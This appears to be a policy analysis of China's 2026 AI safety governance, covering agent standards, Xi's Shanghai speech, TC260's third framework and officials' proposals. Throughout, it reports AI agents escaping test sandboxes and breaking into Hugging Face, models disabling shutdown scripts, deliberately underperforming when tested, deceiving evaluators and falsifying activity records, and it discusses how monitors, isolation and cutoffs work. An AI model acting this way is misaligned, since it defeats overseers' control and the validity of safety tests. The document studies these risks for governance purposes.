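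One part of the agent rules could become binding on companies fairly soon, because the ministries support mandatory standards for agents in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. The fields they named do not include cyberattacks or AI research, where a frontier agent would probably be most dangerous.

Later measures followed the same pattern. In June the authorities published seven national standards on how agents connect to each other, covering identity codes, descriptions of what an agent can do and the use of tools. According to Zhao Yining (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, they provide for common identity checks and full traceability. Yicai gives their number as GB/Z 185—2026. GB/Z marks a guidance document, which is weaker than even a recommended standard. An identity code would help an investigator find out who runs an agent that has caused harm, but an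 attacker would leave it off.

In November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary convention on agents, as *Science and Technology Daily* reported in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). MIIT went further that month by bringing agents pre-installed on phones under the rules that a device must meet before it may connect to China's networks, according to Eastmoney's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026). This gives the ministry leverage over manufacturers. A few days earlier, a state industrial research institute had warned of agents that obtain more powerful credentials without permission and leave no record of any approval. A frontier laboratory's internal agents could do the same, but the phone rules would not cover them.

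### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance at its opening ceremony, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster (PTS, 2026). *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) is the official English text of his speech.

Xi put four questions to the audience. They are a little sharper in the Chinese original of Xi's speech, which Yunnan Province's foreign affairs office published alongside the English:

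- When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, who or what guarantees 安全 (safety or security)?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

The official English version of the third question is about tackling ethical challenges "through adaptive governance" and mostly omits the worry that governance is falling behind.

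Xi then proposed that countries encourage open source and shared innovation, keep AI safe and controllable, protect the diversity of civilisations, and build a global governance framework in which the UN plays an important role. Only the second proposal is about dangerous AI. In it, Xi called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

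The list almost exactly matched what Xi had asked the Politburo for in April 2025. He was describing what all countries should do and did not order anyone to act on it. In the official English, governments are to "put in place" these systems, but the Chinese 推动构建 is closer to "promote the building of" them. In the same paragraph as the call for human control, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, almost certainly a reference to American export controls.

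The new part of the speech came near the end, when Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. China's top leader was now using the technical advisers' term, "loss of control", in public. In the English version of the preceding clause, he called for "precise and effective" oversight, but the Chinese wording is about judging exactly how far regulation should go (尺度), which is a warning against too much regulation as well as too little.

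Xi compared the domestic policy to a fine horse that gallops both fast and steadily. His point was that safety supports speed, which Ding Xuexiang had also argued at Davos with a metaphor about brakes.

The speech's precise commitments were all about spreading AI. Xi said China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He also welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization. The speech gave no number, date or responsible ministry for any safety measure, but it quickly influenced technical work. In the preface to its September framework, TC260 describes the document as an attempt to find the right answers to Xi's four questions.

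### Two expert meetings in the same week

Two days before the speech, the AI committee of the World Internet Conference held a seminar in Beijing on jointly governing frontier AI risks. Ren Xianliang, the conference's secretary-general, gave an address, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, spoke by video. The best account is a thin, AI-generated summary on the financial site JRJ, *“前沿AI安全风险协同治理”研讨会在京召开提三点建议* (2026). According to the summary, participants concluded that model misuse, cyberattacks, false information and cross-border spread were making one another worse, and that no single country, institution or technical approach could handle them alone.

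The meeting issued three recommendations, all about coordination between governments, companies, universities and think tanks. One was to get better at identifying, assessing, monitoring and making decisions about risks as frontier models gain new abilities and spread to new uses. The summary mentions no proposals for a threshold or a power to halt a model, although the scientists in Beijing had made such proposals two years earlier.

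The forum on frontier AI and agent safety, held on 19 July during the Shanghai conference, was more practical. More than 20 experts and policymakers discussed how to monitor frontier risks, how to manage them globally, and "agent loss-of-control risk and emergency management". Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reports that the organisers released five pieces of work there, ranging from technical tools and rules for grading risk to emergency plans and a survey of the field.

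The emergency plans for runaway agents are the most interesting of the five items. Leaders had been calling for emergency response since April 2025 without describing what it would involve, and experts were now at least drafting plans. None of the five had official force. Sina Tech's description of them as a complete safety management system is generous, since an emergency plan needs someone with the authority to carry it out.

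### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious case was under way abroad during these meetings. In mid-July an AI belonging to OpenAI got into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its AI's role a few days later.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Researchers had lowered the models' safeguards to find the limit of their ability, but had barred them from direct access to the internet. The agents got out anyway and, inferring that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, entered its servers and searched them. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cybersecurity incident.

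The incident partly fit the loss of control described in Chinese documents. It was much more serious than a phone assistant ordering the wrong meal. The agents obtained outside access on their own, entering other people's servers, and acted against their developer's explicit limits, which matches the opening of TC260's scenario. But OpenAI attributed this to the agents pursuing their assigned goal too single-mindedly, which is far from seeking power over humans.

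The case is also a fair test of the system that Xi had just described, which would have needed monitoring to detect that the agents had left the test environment, a warning to Hugging Face, and an emergency response to shut the agents down. Only OpenAI was in a position to do the monitoring. To get early warning of such an event, a government would need its own people or instruments inside the laboratory, or a rule requiring developers to report at once. Chinese leaders had not publicly proposed either.

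### Chinese reactions

Xi probably finished the Shanghai speech before anyone in Beijing knew that an AI was responsible for the break-in, so his line about preventing loss of control is unlikely to have been a response to it. Chinese commentators soon linked the two.

On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary under the name Zhong Yan about who should take the blame if AI slips out of control. Zhong began, "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened," and then compared the agents to a pupil who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

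Zhong explained the danger to a general audience using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole planet into them. The AI has no malice, but it removes whatever stands in its way. Zhong concluded that an AI's actions can be unsafe even if everything it says has been checked and found safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in a way its designers never imagined. The same criticism applies to China's own chatbot test, which examines single answers, though Zhong did not make that connection.

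The commentary also described disagreement among experts. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of AI completely escaping control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thought that people who fear a takeover were projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who regard the risk as real.

Zhong argued that the European Union regulated AI too strictly, which was bad for innovation, while the United States let the market lead and paid too little attention to safety. Zhong said the American approach made it very likely that AI would "derail" and cited the break-in as proof. Zhong called for faster governance during development and explicitly rejected refusing to develop or use AI.

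The requests to companies were short. The world's leading AI firms should:

- proceed with research and development prudently
- fit large models with the necessary guardrails
- make sure that they deploy frontier models safely
- guard against systemic risks

Zhong called for clear limits on agents' decisions and behaviour, a way to trace their actions, and warnings of risk. Much of this repeats the May guidelines. The commentary did not ask governments to license such tests, require firms to report escapes, or set up a line of communication between Beijing and Washington for the next escape.

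Blaming American policy is partly justified. A developer decided on its own judgement to run a dangerous test with weakened safeguards and inadequate isolation. A legal requirement for outside approval might have prevented the test.

However, China's Interim Measures exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could have run the same internal test without filing anything under them. Unlike the Measures, the May guidelines apply the principle of safety and controllability to research as well as deployment, but they are not binding. The argument also became weaker in August, when a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

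A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website is less authoritative than an essay in the journal itself, but it is decent evidence of how the Party wanted the public to understand the incident. In this account, the danger was real, American neglect had caused it, and China's approach was a sensible middle course between Washington's and Brussels's. This is an argument for controls in general, but it would require very little of Chinese developers.

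Scholars were less interested in blame. *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports that several scholars at a China Association for Science and Technology forum in Beijing on 25 July said absolute safety was hard to achieve and the aim should be to reduce risk as far as possible. Zeng Yi of Renmin University said a research team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. Zeng took this to mean that many risks had yet to appear, but models may never pick up some of these behaviours, since human vices partly depend on having a body and a life to live.

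Zeng proposed building models that can perceive themselves, take another's point of view and develop moral judgement from within, alongside governance by many parties. Chen Xiaoping, who heads a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, wanted each kind of AI to meet its own technical and operating requirements, with people checking the results where necessary. Chen also worried that when generative AI drives agents, it becomes unclear who is responsible for an accident. In their reported remarks, neither scholar proposed the kind of control that could have stopped the July test.

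The break-in also gave Chinese developers an argument for their open-weight models. Hugging Face said that it had analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less helpful (The Straits Times). Defenders need a model that will discuss attack code. But such a model will often discuss it with attackers too, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

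### Sun Xiaobo on AI legislation

In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. In March 2025, the legislature had promised only to "strengthen" such research, so the wording had become somewhat more urgent.

It also matched the State Council's legislative plan for 2026, which called for faster progress on laws for the healthy development of AI, together with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and important uses of the technology (*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*). Laws on computing power and algorithms could regulate frontier models during training, which the filing system cannot do, but they could equally be about building more data centres and protecting trade secrets.

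Sun described work in progress. The Foreign Ministry does not draft domestic AI law, and even accelerated research can go on for a long time before a bill reaches the legislature.

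## The third AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2026

TC260 released the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan, while lawmakers were still researching broader AI legislation. The document has 48 pages of Chinese followed by an English translation. It is not binding on companies, but it describes misbehavior by frontier models more directly than any other guidance issued by a Chinese state body.

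### Who wrote it and what force it has

TC260 compiled the framework under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's release notice names two of the bodies that took part, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and also mentions unnamed research institutes and companies. Staff from the two named bodies then explained the document on state television. In 2025, an official from the national computer emergency response centre had done this, according to Geopolitechs.

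The framework is not mandatory, according to Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. In a state television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. In the Chinese transcript, published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen uses the word "ruler" (尺子), meaning something regulators can measure companies against. The China Daily article introduces the framework as something "the Chinese government issued", which makes it sound like an order.

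A measuring standard can matter a good deal to a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot, but it matters less to a laboratory that has nothing to file. Wen also argues that customers will trust companies that follow the advice. This is plausible for phone assistants and hospital software, where buyers ask about safety, but few customers will ask what a developer's unreleased model did during testing.

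### A warning about AI that improves itself

The preface begins by describing how AI changed in a year. Models can plan longer tasks and remember more, agents use tools and work across applications, and AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 says that, as a result, cyberattacks have become more automated and can run at larger scale, and failures in cyberspace now spread into the physical world.

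The framework then covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which helps to build a better one still. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend of this kind. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

A year earlier, the committee had written about a sudden leap in intelligence as something that might happen. The new preface describes a trend that has started to show (已显现出). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, treats the passage as one of several Chinese acknowledgements of danger, but the summary printed with the column says that AI "may show" the trend, which is weaker than the original.

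The framework's response is much milder than its diagnosis. In 2024, scientists at the Beijing dialogue said that no AI should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and help. TC260 does not describe improvement without approval, so the trend it reports may not have crossed that line. Still, a regulator who took the preface seriously would want to know how much of a laboratory's research its own models now do and how closely people check that work, and a call for vigilance does not provide that information.

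### Catastrophic risks and human control

The first sentence of the governing principles makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing and defusing risk the starting point and end goal. Officials can accurately quote it to support either speeding up a project or holding it back.

The framework aims to actively study consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is notable for a Chinese standards committee because such guidelines could set out what developers should do when a model shows signs of being able to cause a disaster. But the framework proposes only to study them, and its principles do not define a catastrophe or say whether the consensus would be among Chinese institutions or among governments. The closest they come to a definition is the first numbered principle, which calls for prompt measures against risks to the public's rights,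 social interests, national security, and "human survival and development".

The fifth principle has the same title as in 2025, "trusted application and preventing loss of control". It calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had listed the same four systems in the same order in Shanghai two months earlier, and TC260 also kept the cautious wording "promote the building of".

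The principle's leading example of a risk is agents' "behavioural loss of control", the phrase the CAC used in May for assistants that exceed their permissions. "Loss of control" has other meanings elsewhere in the document. In the part on robots, it refers to a single machine that malfunctions and disrupts the group it works with. In the introduction to the risk list, TC260 writes that AI may even escape human control altogether, and classes this as a "derivative" risk, alongside effects on society, culture and the environment.

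The translated table of contents uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for that last category of risks, although the Chinese term (衍生) is the same.

### Models that resist shutdown and fool their testers

TC260 puts some alarming behaviour in the derivative category, but it lists "behaviour deviates from expectations" among the inherent defects of models, alongside hallucination (confidently stating things that are false). According to the entry, a model trying to finish a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also actively deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

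Placing the new entry among model defects is sensible because engineers are responsible for those. Framework 1.0 had put its loss-of-control scenario under ethics, which an engineer would reasonably have left to someone else. Accepting the new entry also requires believing only that the model is pursuing a task too hard, not that it wants power.

A box beside the entry gives three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to reports from the industry:

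- Some models, told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real systems outside.

The box names no companies or models. The last case is almost certainly the break-in at Hugging Face, so an incident from July was in a national guidance document by mid-September, far sooner than most governments would manage.

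TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt an AI's operation, as well as the validity of safety evaluations. The evaluation problem affects the committee's own chatbot standard, which relies on testers asking questions and counting acceptable answers. Much of the testing that scientists and laboratories have proposed for frontier models uses a more elaborate form of the same method. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a good result may show only that it behaved well during the test.

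Testers can partly address this by making the test look like ordinary work, comparing the model's behaviour in both settings, or retraining it briefly to see whether hidden skills appear. But the cases in the box come from other people's experiments and accidents, so they are better evidence that TC260 follows the research than that any Chinese institution can detect this behaviour itself.

The shutdown cases also show that the "one-click control" of the 2025 framework is useless if it is a script the model can edit. It has to be somewhere the model has no permission to access, such as in the system that supplies the model's computing power.

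Another entry covers attacks on models. Flaws in chips, computing platforms or the networks between data centres could let an attacker alter a model, hijack its training or steal its parameters. For a frontier model, theft may be the most serious of these, because the thief gets the model without the developer's monitoring. In a political entry immediately after the technical ones, the framework accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. The complaint fits the broad meaning of 安全, which can treat both losing access to American chips and losing control of a model as safety risks.

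### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

The framework has a separate category for AI's impact on cybersecurity, with three entries. The first is misuse. An attacker can now use everyday language to have AI carry out a complex attack, or build and spread an autonomous cyberweapon. The second is that defences are falling behind. Most of them look for known patterns, such as the signature of a known virus, and TC260 thinks this method faces "structural" failure against attacks that adapt as they go. The third is that uneven AI development will upset the balance of cyber power, presumably between countries.

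The third entry describes a cyberattack that involves no malicious person. An agent with a legitimate task violates a rule, forms the intention to attack by itself and breaks into a system. In a serious case, this could cause a large cyber incident with no warning. The Hugging Face break-in demonstrated this danger. Earlier frameworks treated loss of control as a distant scenario and cyberattacks as something people do with tools, and Chinese documents had mostly kept the two subjects apart. This entry joins them by describing an attack that is itself a loss of control.

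A company can reduce misuse by checking who its customers are and refusing suspicious requests, but neither step helps when the customer is honest and the request is harmless. According to a second box, agents have permission to use networks, run programs and handle files, so faulty reasoning turns directly into a real operation when the constraints on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its environment and the real-time monitoring are all inadequate. The box also reports that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated attacks of many steps, broken the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks.

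The box amounts to a short checklist for anyone who runs such a test. A laboratory in Hangzhou that wanted to measure how well its new model can hack, for example, would train the model to respect limits, run it on machines with no route to the internet, and monitor its actions with software that can cut it off at once. If the training fails, the isolation should still contain the model, and if the isolation has a hole, the monitoring software should detect the unexpected traffic. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the first safeguard in July, so containment depended on isolation and monitoring.

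### The faults of closed models and of open ones

In its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises both closed and open-weight models. It says both have problems when developers do too little alignment (getting a model to follow intended rules) during training, but its other criticisms of the two differ.

The developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanism alone. According to the entry, the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the model distinguishes poorly between situations. The last criticism matches Hugging Face's experience with restricted American models after the break-in. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work.

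With an open model, somebody may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanism, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The entry criticizes both open and closed models, but the faults of open models are harder to fix. A regulator could order a closed developer to explain its rules or admit an auditor at short notice, but no order can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The criticism of open models is probably the more important one for a model that can attack a power grid, and it applies mainly to the kind of release that Beijing encourages.

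The framework does address what happens after release. In the fuller transcript carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interviewer said that it specifies prohibited acts and draws red lines for downloading and using open models. By this description, the red lines apply to people who download and use a model, whereas the scientists' red lines and the Shanghai laboratory's zones were meant to stop developers from building or releasing a dangerous one. A prohibition in a voluntary document will not deter someone who intends to commit a crime with a downloaded model.

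### Grading a chatbot and a frontier model

Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading risk by three factors, which the second governing principle also lists: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. Safeguards should match the grade, with stricter ones for risky systems and few for harmless ones. Wen described this as a "dynamic" balance, in which the safeguards rise or fall with the risks that appear as a product develops.

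The table uses the factors to compare a homework chatbot with a frontier model at two stages of its life cycle. The judgements are illustrative, and a Chinese regulator might make different ones.

| Factor | Homework chatbot with ten million users | Frontier model used by 200 engineers inside its developer | The same frontier model after launch, running software for power companies |
|---|---|---|---|
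| Setting | Low to moderate, since the users are children | Looks low, because it is internal research | High |
| Intelligence | Modest | Very high | Very high |
| Scale | Large | Tiny | Large |

The launched frontier model would belong at or near "extremely serious", the highest of the five levels in the 2025 edition. The chatbot would belong somewhere in the lower half, despite its many users, because a wrong answer about fractions does limited damage.

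The model inside the laboratory is the hardest to grade. It has few users and no critical infrastructure depends on it, so a grader who averaged the three factors would give it a middle grade, perhaps the same as the chatbot's. But the July incident happened at this stage. Using the highest factor instead would give the laboratory model a high grade, but it would do the same for every popular chatbot because it has many users. For the dangers that concern frontier-safety researchers, the better rule would assign a high grade for very high intelligence alone, but not for a large number of users alone.

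Judging the "setting" needs similar care, because "internal research" may mean that a model is writing its successor's code or practising attacks. The intelligence factor depends on tests that, according to TC260, some models deliberately fail, which would lower their grade.

The committee has been turning the idea of grading into formal standards. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes a TC260 draft that follows a January 2026 practice guide and covers physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm as well as conventional cybersecurity. The draft classifies applications, which suits a regulator who deals with hospitals and carmakers, but a model in a laboratory may not yet have an application to classify.

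### A longer appendix on agents

The appendices give more space to agents than to any other subject. The risk-management framework for agents in Appendix 2 takes up nine pages in Chinese, compared with three for the grading principles. In the main text, TC260 divides the risks of agents into four kinds, which correspond to the agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls and its memory.

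The examples below involve an agent that maintains the software of a city's water company. The examples and safeguards illustrate how each kind of risk might arise and where someone could step in.

| Kind of risk | What could go wrong at the water company | A point at which to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief steals the agent's credentials, or the agent has rights to the pumps that it never needed | Short-lived credentials, with access only to the files for the current task |
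| Reasoning and planning | Told to fix a fault quickly, the agent decides to switch off the alarm that reports it | A person approves any change to alarms |
| Calling tools | Someone has planted false data in a tool that the agent consults | Software checks the tool's answers against the sensors |
| Memory | The agent remembers a false instruction and acts on it a month later | Staff can inspect and wipe the memory |

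Most of these risks involve either an outsider who tricks the agent or an owner who gave it too much access. Security departments are already familiar with controls against them, and the May guidelines on detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour take a similar approach. These controls would also make a frontier agent safer. The agents in the OpenAI test, however, had not been tricked. The planning entry comes closest to that case, since it includes agents that stray from their path because of the limits of their own reasoning, without outside interference.

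The framework has a parallel set of four risks for robots and other "embodied" AI, covering perception, physical action, interaction with people and coordination in groups. The risk in groups is that one faulty machine, or one planted by an attacker, sets off a chain of failures across a warehouse or a fleet of cars.

### What TC260 asks of developers

The framework's safety guidelines follow an AI system through four stages: research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. The first set is for developers of models and algorithms, so TC260's advice covers laboratory work, which the filing rules for public chatbots do not. CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report based on interviews with officials and experts, describes a division of labour in which government improves the rules, standards and monitoring, and companies build safety into every step of a product,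 from design to retirement.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV that testing has three layers. A company assesses its own system, a third party verifies the results, and regulators spot-check some cases. The tests should change as the technology does and run through the whole process, including in emergencies.

Each layer would help in assessing a frontier model. The developer knows the model best but has the strongest motive to find it safe. An outside tester lacks that motive but may get only limited access, and a spot check gives both a reason to be honest. Adding layers helps less if they all use the same questions, because a model that recognises the test will pass it each time. The arrangement also requires competent outside testers and officials who can judge their competence. Li spoke as though the system already existed. If it does, it mainly covers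 the content and security of products on the market.

Another official was more candid about the gaps in China's testing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for how well a model's guardrails work. His list omits dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do if it agreed to a dangerous request or if somebody had removed its guardrails. A guardrail test measures only whether the model refuses such a request.

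The third AI Safety Governance Framework calls for companies to be able to trace what their systems do and to have internal emergency procedures, so that they can discover a problem, locate its source and deal with it. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance proposed that trade associations pass on incidents and warnings to their members. This could work fairly well for software flaws, where other companies can learn from one company's incident, but a laboratory whose model has escaped from a test has much stronger reasons not to report it.

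The framework makes permanent human control a governing principle, and its entry on misbehaving models lists the ability to interrupt a model among the things now in doubt. In practice, this requires a person to approve important steps while an agent is working properly, and a mechanism that acts faster than a person to cut it off when it isn't. Human approval is easy to adopt in an office where a manager already signs off payments. The cutoff mechanism has to be ready before anyone runs a powerful model, and developers need to test it on a model that has a reason to resist.

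**Sandboxes.** The framework devotes a full section to building a "flexible, dynamic and controllable" environment for regulatory sandboxes. Under the first governing principle, sandboxes are meant to provide room for error and correction, and Li used nearly the same words. Room for error suits a delivery robot that might stop at the wrong door. Whether it suits a frontier model depends on which rules officials relax. They could let a company try a new agent with a few hundred volunteers while requiring strict isolation, but they should not treat an escape from isolation as an error the trial is meant to tolerate.

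### What changed from the 2025 edition

The state broadcaster CCTV presented careful grading as one of the new edition's strengths, reporting that the framework put more emphasis than earlier versions on classifying risks and matching measures to them. The new edition may be more detailed, but the three grading factors are unchanged from 2025, and SESEC had already credited the second edition with guidelines for each stage of the life cycle.

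| Subject | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | A sudden leap in intelligence might happen | A self-accelerating trend has begun to show |
| Principle on control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Same title, with misbehaving agents as the leading example |
| Agents and robots | No separate risk categories | A category for each, and an appendix on agents |
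| Open models | Inherited flaws; criminals could train "malicious models" | Removable safeguards and copies that nobody can repair; prohibited acts for people who download models |
| Grading factors | Use, intelligence and scale | The same |
| Guidelines | Arranged by stage of the life cycle | The same |
| Legal force | None | None |

In the interview excerpts that China Daily printed, Wen said the framework had widened steadily, with the first edition covering the technology and its applications, the second adding effects on jobs and ethics, and the third adding agents. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because the first edition already covered ethical risks. The larger change is in the evidence. The boxes in the 2026 edition describe things that models have done, in tests and in at least one real attack, whereas the 2024 and 2025 editions described things that AI might do one day.

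### Thresholds, stopping and reporting

The principles and risk entries set no capability threshold at which a developer must act on a worrying test result. TC260 writes that models can hide their abilities and complete simulated attacks, but does not specify how much of either is too much. The grading factors could eventually lead to a threshold if a regulator decided that systems above a certain level of intelligence need approval. The first edition's idea of registering systems above a certain capacity would have been a start. None of the officials and experts who explained the new framework to state media mentioned a number, a benchmark or a named test.

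The third AI Safety Governance Framework did not mention a condition for stopping either. Its call for "prompt measures" against risks to human survival could cover a halt to training, but it could equally mean adding a filter. Emergency response could also cover a halt. The Shanghai laboratory's red zone, by comparison, has an explicit instruction to suspend development or deployment, although it too is voluntary.

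A framework cannot create a legal duty, so even a sentence with "shall" in it would not oblige a company to tell the CAC about an escaped agent. If regulators later found out that a company had kept silent, they could hold that against it, using the framework as the standard for judging its conduct (Wen's "ruler").

Group standards, which are voluntary standards set by an association, could give some of the framework more force. Tang told CCTV that security firms and their customers could write them, and that some could become industry or national standards. A test for whether a model tampers with its own shutdown would be a good candidate because it is narrow, an assessor can check the result, and TC260 has already published the reason for having one.

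## Proposals from the security minister, the planning agency and state experts, September to December 2026

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its third framework, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published a signed article on AI in 中国网信, a CAC magazine. Over the next twelve weeks, a safety specialist at CAICT, an official from the planning agency, an essayist in *Qiushi* and the cyber police also made proposals. Some of these would fill gaps in TC260's framework, but Chen, the most senior of the group, was mainly worried about other issues.

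### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen describes AI as the main battlefield of global technological competition in his opening paragraph, which Caixin reprinted in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). He asks for faster work on a system to prevent and control AI's security risks, and links this to the five-year plan's goal of modernising national security.

Before turning to the dangers, he goes through Xi's guidance on AI under eight headings. The first is that China must treat AI as a strategic industry. The second is that innovation is the main driving force and security is the "baseline requirement" (David Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Like most Chinese policy on AI, the article starts by putting development first, with security as its condition.

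Chen named six risks, according to the numbering in the Chinese text in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), and Rao (2026) also counts six in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists espionage and data protection separately, though Chen treats them as one risk, so a reader could count seven or eight. Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, gave a separate list of five AI security challenges at a press conference on 1 September, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

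| Chen's risk | What he describes | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts spread rumours and stir up conflict at low cost | "Hostile forces" and people with bad motives |
| Cyberattack and defence | AI finds flaws in bulk, links them into a route of attack and completes complex hacks | New American models; some countries and organisations |
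| Spying and leaks | AI tools collect state data, trade secrets and personal information | Foreign intelligence services; careless users in China |
| Unequal technological development | Export blacklists, technology controls and closed ecosystems split supply chains | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility, with laws lagging behind | The spread of AI through society |
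| Military conflict | AI combines intelligence, identifies targets and supports decisions | Foreign armed forces, with the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel as the example |

Foreign governments or products are central to at least four of the six items on Chen's list. They are probably central to the first, political security, as well, since Chen writes of hostile forces waging a war of opinion against China. He supports putting political security first with figures on how far AI has spread. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, and the country's models processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Chen takes this to mean that a machine-made false story can now reach a very large audience.

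The entry on cyberattacks comes closest to the concerns of frontier-safety researchers. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which finding software flaws becomes an industry and AI systems fight one another. He says the models greatly reduce the skill and money an attacker needs and so threaten China's critical infrastructure. The same reasoning would apply to an equally capable Chinese model, but he gives no Chinese example.

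The six risks do not include a model escaping its developer's control. Chen mentions the OpenClaw agent, but he is worried about someone remotely taking over the device it runs on, not about the agent itself. This fits his ministry's counter-intelligence job, which is to look for the person or government behind an attack. One of the strongest security voices in the government was therefore asking for controls without mentioning loss of control, which TC260 described the next day.

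China Daily summarises the measures that Chen proposed:

- closer coordination between government departments, with stronger security reviews
- an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning
- more research into where AI is heading, and into basic technologies such as chips and software
- faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight

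The last measure may be the most important for frontier models, because a law that covered research and development could apply to a model that a company keeps inside its laboratory, which the Interim Measures on chatbots exempt. The effect of the other measures depends heavily on what officials look for. A "security review" could mean testing a Chinese developer's new model, but it could just as easily mean checking foreign software before a power company buys it. A platform that monitors the internet for deepfakes and data leaks would not detect an experiment going wrong on a laboratory's own machines. Given the six risks, Chen was probably thinking first of foreign software and the internet.

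### Hu Naying on models that cross the line

Hu Naying's article *AI越界警示* (2026), published on 28 October by a newspaper of the Xinhua news agency, addresses the danger that Chen left out. Hu, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, had signed the scientists' Shanghai statement the year before. Hu writes that AI risk is moving from harmful words to harmful actions, and calls this 行为越界, behaviour that goes beyond the limits of a task or what someone has authorised.

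Hu describes three ways it can start. A person may deliberately trick the model, the model may find a forbidden route to its goal on its own, or someone may set up the test environment badly, leaving a security gap. The recent cases vary considerably in seriousness. One model fetched the answers to a test from outside instead of solving the problems. Another inferred that its target might be a real system, concluded that this was part of the test, and continued. A third created false identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records after people questioned it.

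#### What CAICT's tests found

CAICT ran tests to reproduce this behaviour. Hu reports that under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. The institute also found that a model may widen the scope of its operations on its own when something blocks its goal.

This evidence is more direct than what TC260 offered in September, because a state institute was reporting behaviour it had seen itself, while TC260 had relied on industry reports. Hu's article does not revise CAICT's 2025 ranking of loss of control as a medium-low priority, but that ranking would be hard to repeat after these tests.

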